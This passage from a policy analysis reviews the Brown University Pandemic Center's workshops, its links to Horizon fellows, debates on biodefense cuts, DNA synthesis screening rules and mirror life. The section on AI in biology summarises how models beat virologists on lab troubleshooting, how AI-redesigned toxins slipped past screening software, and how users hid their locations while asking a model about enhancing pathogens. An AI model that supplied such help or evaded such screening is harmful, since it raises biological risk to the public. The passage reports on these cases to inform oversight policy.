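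The 2024 event had the most senior government speakers. Friedrichs, a retired major general, was director of the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, and Rozo was vice chair of a congressional commission on biotechnology and national security. Participants practiced pitching policy ideas and took part in a simulation. The Brown University Pandemic Center's *2024 Game Changers Workshop for Biosecurity Policy Inspires Next Generation Experts* (2024) names more than 30 speakers and facilitators. Friedrichs's keynote shows that the center could attract a senior White House official, but he was there to address people at the start of their careers, not to consult the center on policy.

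Parker opened the third workshop, according to the Brown University Pandemic Center's *2025 Horizon Game Changers Workshop for Biosecurity Policy* (2025). More than 50 people attended, including Brown undergraduates and graduate students. They met more than two dozen experts from federal agencies, congressional offices and other organizations.

After the 2024 workshop, 94% of participants said they were more excited about contributing to the field, and 93% said so in 2025. Such numbers are normal for a well-run event and are poor evidence about careers. The participants had applied because they were already interested, and they answered soon after hearing the speakers. The center has published no later survey showing how many of them took a policy job. It also has no comparison group, so some of those who did might have done so anyway. The rise from 76% to 81% amounts to only two or three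 people in a group of 50.

The comments are more informative. One undergraduate had hesitated about working in government because they did not know what careers existed, and someone at the 2024 event learned that moving into the field might be easier than they had expected. A weekend is plausibly enough time to fill such gaps in knowledge.

The center also runs a separate fellowship, Game Changers, which now serves professionals in Africa. The first fellows worked with organizations such as CEPI and Gavi, so the fellowship does little to staff the US government. Brown students have a more direct route into government. Cameron and James teach a course, Pandemic Game Changers, in Providence and Washington, and one of their teaching assistants, Yuliya Velhan, interned one summer at the White House pandemic office. The center has also mentored students interning at the Surgeon General's office.

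### The Horizon fellows at Brown

The center has hosted five Horizon fellows: Britt Lampert, Sabrina Chwalek, Temi Ibitoye, Sarah Winthrope and Oluwatosin Akande. They contributed technical knowledge and learned to analyze policies and write for decision-makers. Chwalek and Ibitoye also helped run the 2024 workshop.

The later careers of the five would be the best test of this route, but the center doesn't report them, and no later government post is publicly documented for any of the five. The center's partners had trained Chwalek before she came to Brown. She was a research assistant at Horizon, where she helped organize a workshop on biosecurity careers. She then consulted for NTI on AI and biosecurity, according to the Brown University Pandemic Center's *Sabrina Chwalek*.

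Horizon can also place people in government without Brown's help. Byron Cohen, a Harvard-trained epidemiologist, was a Horizon fellow in the White House pandemic office, where he helped coordinate federal research spending, according to the US-Ireland Alliance's *Byron Cohen*. Someone who attended a Brown workshop and later became a Horizon fellow might have gotten their government job because of either organization or for other reasons.

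The two organizations also overlap at senior levels. Cameron is on Horizon's advisory board, as Matheny was when he spoke in 2023. Guerra, the other speaker that year, now works at RAND, which Matheny leads, and sits on the National Academies committee with Cameron.

### The criticism of Horizon

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became Horizon's first group of fellows. The three senators who led the work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. In Fortune's newsletter, Lazzaro (2023) called the influence covert.

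The arrangement is legal under a 1970 law that lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people who work temporarily in government. The AAAS fellowships with which Cameron and Lagoudas began are an older example of outside support for such posts. The critics objected to this funder's interests. Open Philanthropy wanted policymakers to take catastrophic risks from AI seriously. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that Congress would neglect harms AI was already causing, such as bias and loss of privacy, and would adopt licensing rules that protected the biggest companies.

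Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the program does not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for their views on AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. It also denied that money was a motive, and argued that strict rules would cost the leading AI companies most. But Open Philanthropy had said in a 2022 document that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also said it valued ideological diversity. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

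Politico showed that the fellows had access and worked on the relevant subjects, but it did not identify a provision that a fellow had put into a bill to suit the funder. Senator Martin Heinrich's office and the House Science Committee both said their own staff supervised their fellows. The case for disclosure is stronger because it does not depend on proof of influence. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, said people should know where such fellows come from.

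The criticism returned in late 2025, this time over limits on selling advanced chips to China. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority for those chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had helped with it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon answered that it takes no policy positions and that hosts decide what its fellows work on. By then it had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, so a simple partisan explanation is unlikely.

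Horizon's funding has grown and become harder to trace. Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, gave it $11.8 million in 2023. In 2024, Horizon received $7.5 million through the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million through Vanguard Charitable, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Both organizations manage charitable accounts for other donors, so these entries don't show who gave the money.

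Neither Politico nor the Washington Examiner mentioned the Pandemic Center. The only person from Brown in the Politico article was Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist and critic of Horizon, who called the focus on cataclysmic AI risk "speculative science fiction."

The dispute still has some bearing on the center, which has hosted Horizon's fellows and taken a grant from Horizon's original funder. Stretton's objection applies less to a fellow at a university, who isn't drafting laws for a senator. The center also discloses the partnership, names the fellows and lists Coefficient Giving among its funders. It does not say who paid the five fellows. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy paid fellows at think tanks through Horizon. If it paid the fellows at Brown the same way, the center had skilled staff whose cost does not appear in its known grants.

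## The center in debates over biodefense strategy and AI in biology

Nuzzo and Cameron argue that cuts to public health make a biological attack on the United States more likely. *Dropping U.S. Biodefenses*, which Cameron co-wrote for Just Security, is the fullest statement of this view. It came out in April 2025, days after the Trump administration began firing thousands of people at the Department of Health and Human Services.

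The argument starts from the premise that an outbreak requires much the same response whether the pathogen came from an animal, a laboratory accident or an enemy. Responders have to notice the first cases, identify the pathogen, and get tests, drugs and vaccines to patients. The Department of Health and Human Services has much of the country's capacity for this work. The administration planned to shrink the department from 82,000 full-time employees to 62,000. The CDC would lose 2,400 people, the Food and Drug Administration 3,500 and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) 1,200.

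The article also argues that the ability to detect a pathogen quickly and contain it helps deter enemies from releasing one, and that a country that visibly loses this ability becomes a more attractive target. It compares the cuts to unilateral disarmament. Nuzzo writes in her letter for the Brown Pandemic Center's 2025–2026 impact report that biological weapons "look better than ever to our enemies."

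The administration said it could save money and focus on chronic illness without harming critical services. Its 2026 budget request would have cut programs labeled as biodefense by about 11%, but it proposed far larger cuts to the state and local health departments that would handle the first cases. Actual biodefense spending fell only slightly in 2025 from its 2024 peak, according to an analysis by the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank.

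The claim that weakness invites attack has the least evidence of any part of the argument. Neither Cameron's article nor Nuzzo's letter names a government or group that has become more willing to use a biological weapon. A terrorist who mainly wants to cause fear may not care how fast the United States can make a vaccine. A hostile state may care more about retaliation, which depends on whether the United States can prove who was responsible. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, whose Harvard report treats resilience as a form of deterrence, try to address this problem with a chapter on attribution, or tracing an outbreak to its source. They credit Cameron with that part.

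Al Mauroni, a writer on weapons of mass destruction, rejects treating all biological threats together. Mauroni's *U.S. Biopreparedness Needs Direction, But Does This Study Provide It?* lists five separate jobs: preventing disease, responding to bioterrorism, protecting troops, keeping laboratories safe and protecting farms. Different agencies do these jobs, and different congressional committees fund them. Mauroni suspects that public health advocates blur the categories to get security money, and regards natural disease as by far the greater danger.

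This is a good objection to a single biodefense budget. It is less damaging to the center's first premise, because Mauroni accepts that medical response and recovery have much in common whatever the cause. A hospital needs the same beds and tests for a natural outbreak as for an attack. But a well-staffed health department can't stop someone from buying dangerous DNA, and more measles vaccination wouldn't help the FBI identify an attacker. The center's argument therefore supports spending on public health but doesn't show that such spending is enough.

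### The directorate Cameron led

The NSC's directorate for global health security and biodefense has closed twice since Cameron helped set it up. The White House created it in fall 2016 after a costly and mishandled response to Ebola in West Africa, according to the think tank CSIS. In May 2018, the first Trump administration dissolved the senior director's post, just as the Democratic Republic of the Congo confirmed a new Ebola outbreak. An NSC spokesperson called it a reorganization. Cameron, then at NTI, said it was unclear who in the White House would be in charge during a pandemic and wanted the problem "immediately rectified," Shawna Williams reported in The Scientist.

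The directorate returned under Biden, and so did Cameron, who had worked on the presidential transition. By the end of Biden's administration, as many as 30 people at the White House worked on biosecurity, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026). Most were gone within months of Trump's return, and at times nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity.

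Gerald Parker, the Texas A&M specialist who has worked with the center, led what remained of the NSC's biosecurity directorate as senior director for biosecurity and pandemic response. According to Think Global Health, he was never appointed director of the separate White House pandemic office, though several outlets reported that he had been. His resignation in July 2025 left both the directorate and the pandemic office empty. Three months later, he gave the keynote at the center's workshop in Washington.

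In July 2026, with Ebola spreading in Central Africa, the White House put Sara Brenner, a former Food and Drug Administration official, in charge of the pandemic office. Rachel Idowu, a CDC epidemiologist, returned to the NSC as director of bioresponse. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* reported that Brenner was the only official in an office that had 15 employees at its peak in 2024. Former officials praised both appointments but thought two people were far too few. The White House replied that three of its councils shared the work. Psaki's old post of US coordinator for global health security was still vacant in August, according to KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government*.

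The NSC has a bioresponse official again, but no team comparable to the one Cameron ran. Her public criticism in 2018 did not save the directorate. It returned after COVID-19 and a change of president, and the 2026 appointments followed the Ebola outbreak. Epidemics explain this history better than advice from outside government.

### The CSIS report

Paul Friedrichs, who led the same directorate before running the pandemic office, was the lead author of a plan to rebuild this capacity, *Protecting Americans from Biological Threats*. The February 2026 report presents the conclusions of a group that CSIS convened in the fall of 2025 to find quick and affordable fixes. Cameron helped with the report, and the Gates Foundation, one of the Brown center's funders, supported it.

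Friedrichs and three coauthors make 22 recommendations. At the top is a White House Office of Biopreparedness, which would be a senior directorate of the NSC with authority to integrate the budgets of the agencies involved. This would bring back Cameron's old directorate and give it more power. Other proposals deal with particular gaps:

- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence would again have a unit that analyzes biological threats. It would watch for foreign weapons programs and assess each year how AI and biotechnology were changing the danger. The administration had eliminated the previous unit.
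- The CDC would take the lead in combining data on outbreaks, which several departments now keep in separate systems. Some public health data still travels by fax. A new network would replace BioWatch, an air-monitoring system that dates from the 2001 anthrax attacks.
- The Commerce Department would get a single body for biosafety and biosecurity. It would set standards, train staff, monitor laboratories and interrupt irresponsible research. No one agency oversees all biological laboratories today.
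- The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would have to work with the companies that build the most advanced AI models on safety and security practices. Institutions subject to US laws, regulations or funding agreements would have to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen their orders and customers.

The government has since come closest to adopting the DNA screening proposal. In November 2026 the White House began requiring it of federally funded scientists, though US law does not require it of everyone. But Trump had ordered a new screening policy in May 2025, several months before the CSIS group started work, so the idea did not start with the group's report. The report may have added to the pressure for the policy, which was already overdue.

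The evidence on the other proposals is weaker. The White House now has more contact with AI companies. OpenAI held several briefings on biological risk with the White House and half a dozen agencies in 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The newspaper attributes the administration's new interest to AI models that proved able to hack into computer networks that spring, which is a more likely cause than a think tank report. The two appointments of July 2026 restored some staff to the White House but did not create an office with budget authority.

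Mauroni liked many of the recommendations but expected the administration to ignore them. He thought Congress would never let a White House office tell it how to fund health research, the military and farm agencies. The obstacle predates Trump. Friedrichs and his coauthors themselves say that every administration since 1996 has published a biological threat strategy or plan, and that Congress has never fully funded one.

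### The center's work on AI

The center's main AI project, BINDER (Bringing Intelligence, Navigation, and Data for Emergency Response), is a tool for health officials and has little to do with the risk of misuse. It grew out of the center's 2024 study of how states and communities had handled COVID-19. In an emergency, a local official may have to decide within hours whether to close a school or what to tell hospitals, and the relevant evidence is scattered across hundreds of documents. BINDER is meant to search data, toolkits and response plans and produce short summaries officials can act on. State and local health agencies and health care leaders would get it first, followed by businesses and schools.

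Cameron leads the team, whose partners include Yale's School of Public Health, the CDC Foundation and Ariadne Labs, a health systems center at Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital. The Brown Pandemic Center describes BINDER as a project in development, so its value is still unproven. A tool like this will have to show officials the source of each piece of advice, because a confidently worded but wrong summary could do serious harm in the first days of an outbreak.

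The center's impact report lists AI-enabled biological risk, dual-use research and mirror life among the subjects on which the center advises US policymakers. AI-enabled biological risk is the chance that AI models help someone obtain, design or release a dangerous agent. That part of the report doesn't describe any specific proposal on AI. The clearest links are through individuals, such as Cameron's seat on the National Academies committee and Chwalek's earlier consulting for NTI.

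Cameron was also one of the core advisers for the Harvard report. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want binding federal rules for AI models and automated laboratories above set thresholds of computing power and biological capability. Developers would have to test models for biological risk before release, watch for misuse afterwards and report incidents. Companies that accepted independent audits could get tax credits or some protection from lawsuits. Cameron's named contributions were on attribution and global cooperation, so her role does not make these AI rules a position of the Brown center.

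### How much AI adds to the risk

Skeptics point out that a biological attack requires getting the materials, growing the pathogen, keeping it alive and spreading it, and that much of the skill comes from practice rather than reading. On this view, a chatbot that explains published biology gives an amateur little that a library would not. Mauroni is "completely not concerned" about the combination of AI and biotechnology. Crystal Grant of the Council on Strategic Risks takes the danger more seriously but told The Washington Post that "the ultimate fears are a ways out."

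The argument about practical skill has become harder to defend. Jassi Pannu, a physician at the Hopkins center, reviewed the evidence for a House subcommittee on 17 December 2025 in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*. Pannu (2025) reported that some language models outperformed expert virologists on a test that includes the unwritten know-how of laboratory work. On another test, leading models beat most human experts at tasks such as designing DNA fragments and managing robotic lab equipment, and the code they wrote ran in a real laboratory. Scharfman and Strahle (2026) write in *Biosecurity Strategy* that by October 2026 models were also beating experts on tests of laboratory troubleshooting.

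Specialized models that learn from biological data rather than human writing pose a different problem, because they could help an expert design something worse than nature has produced. In August 2026 the journal Science published work in which researchers used AI to design new viruses that infect bacteria. Microsoft researchers had earlier used AI to redesign thousands of toxins, on computers only, so that DNA screening software failed to catch them. The researchers then helped fix the software.

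Some people also appear to want this kind of help. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its Claude model how to enhance pathogens or toxins. These cases don't show that the users made any progress, and no test score shows that an amateur could complete a weapon. But good troubleshooting advice helps people with the very obstacle on which the skeptics' argument relies, and the claim that AI adds little is much weaker than it was a few years ago.

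### Oversight proposals and federal rules

Pannu gave the House much more specific advice on AI than the Brown center includes in its account of its policy work. She made five requests to Congress, speaking for herself rather than for Johns Hopkins.

Two of the proposals concern the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models. Pannu wanted it to have the authority to define the few biological AI models that could endanger society, and money to track what language models, AI agents and laboratory robots can do. AI companies may report their safety tests to it, but no federal law requires them to.

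Another request was for controls on data. A model can't easily learn to predict which mutations make a virus more dangerous if its developers lack the experimental results to train it on. Pannu and her colleagues propose five levels of biological data, with stricter controls as the risk rises. Most data would stay open, while approved scientists would work with the most dangerous pathogen data inside secure computing systems.

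Pannu also asked Congress to make sure NIH's revision of its biosafety rules covers designs made by AI. The current guidelines assume that a researcher chooses each genetic change and so can judge the hazard in advance. When a model generates the sequence, the researcher may not know what the changes do. NIH would have to specify when a human expert must review the design.

Her last request was for a law on gene synthesis, the step at which a digital design becomes physical DNA. NTI wants the same. This is also where federal rules have moved furthest. On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the Biden administration's 2024 framework with a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. Scientists with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from certified suppliers. The system works as follows, according to NTI's *New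 U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*:

- Suppliers verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the standards and tests the screening software, where the 2024 framework relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves.
- New benchtop machines refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized, apart from limited offline use.
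- Violators can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years.

Privately funded laboratories and companies fall outside the policy. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of Science's reporting, quotes specialists who welcomed the policy and listed further gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT noted that shorter sequences escape screening. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of the Hopkins center worried about the many benchtop machines already in use and about ways of altering a pathogen that don't require synthetic DNA. She wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness, which would help whether a pandemic was natural or deliberate. Gronvall thus starts from the same premise as Nuzzo and Cameron, and applies it to a threat that screening can only partly contain.

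Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, could extend screening to private buyers. NTI wants Congress to merge them early in its next session and the Commerce Department to issue binding rules within a year of enactment. A law would also be harder for a later president to undo. Melissa Hopkins, a researcher at the Hopkins center, sees unusual support for a law because both parties treat screening as a national security issue and companies want a common standard. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026), she adds that foreign suppliers might adopt American rules to keep access to the US market.

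### Mirror life

The Brown center takes its most definite position on mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things mostly use one. Natural proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail to control it.

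Wilmot James was a primary author of a 2024 paper in Science on the dangers of mirror life. The Brown Pandemic Center now campaigns for a global moratorium on funding for research that would enable mirror life. James and Cameron lead the work with two African partners, the Southern Africa Association for the Advancement of Science and the Science for Africa Foundation. The center says that mirror bacteria would "entirely evade" human immune systems. This is a prediction based on how immunity works, and nobody has built a mirror bacterium to test it.

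The case for acting early against mirror bacteria is still strong. No patient or industry depends on them, so little would be lost by giving them up now, and nobody could remove them once they had spread. The disagreement is mostly about how much a ban should cover. The body breaks down mirror-image molecules slowly, so they could make longer-lasting drugs, and this use doesn't require a mirror organism. Some chemists who work with these molecules object that a living mirror cell is a long way off and that broad limits would stop harmless research.

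A funding moratorium avoids the long negotiation a treaty would need, and it can start with the few foundations and agencies that pay for such work. It does not bind companies using their own money or governments that decline to join, so James is trying to recruit science academies in Africa while the research is still young and few laboratories have a stake in continuing it.
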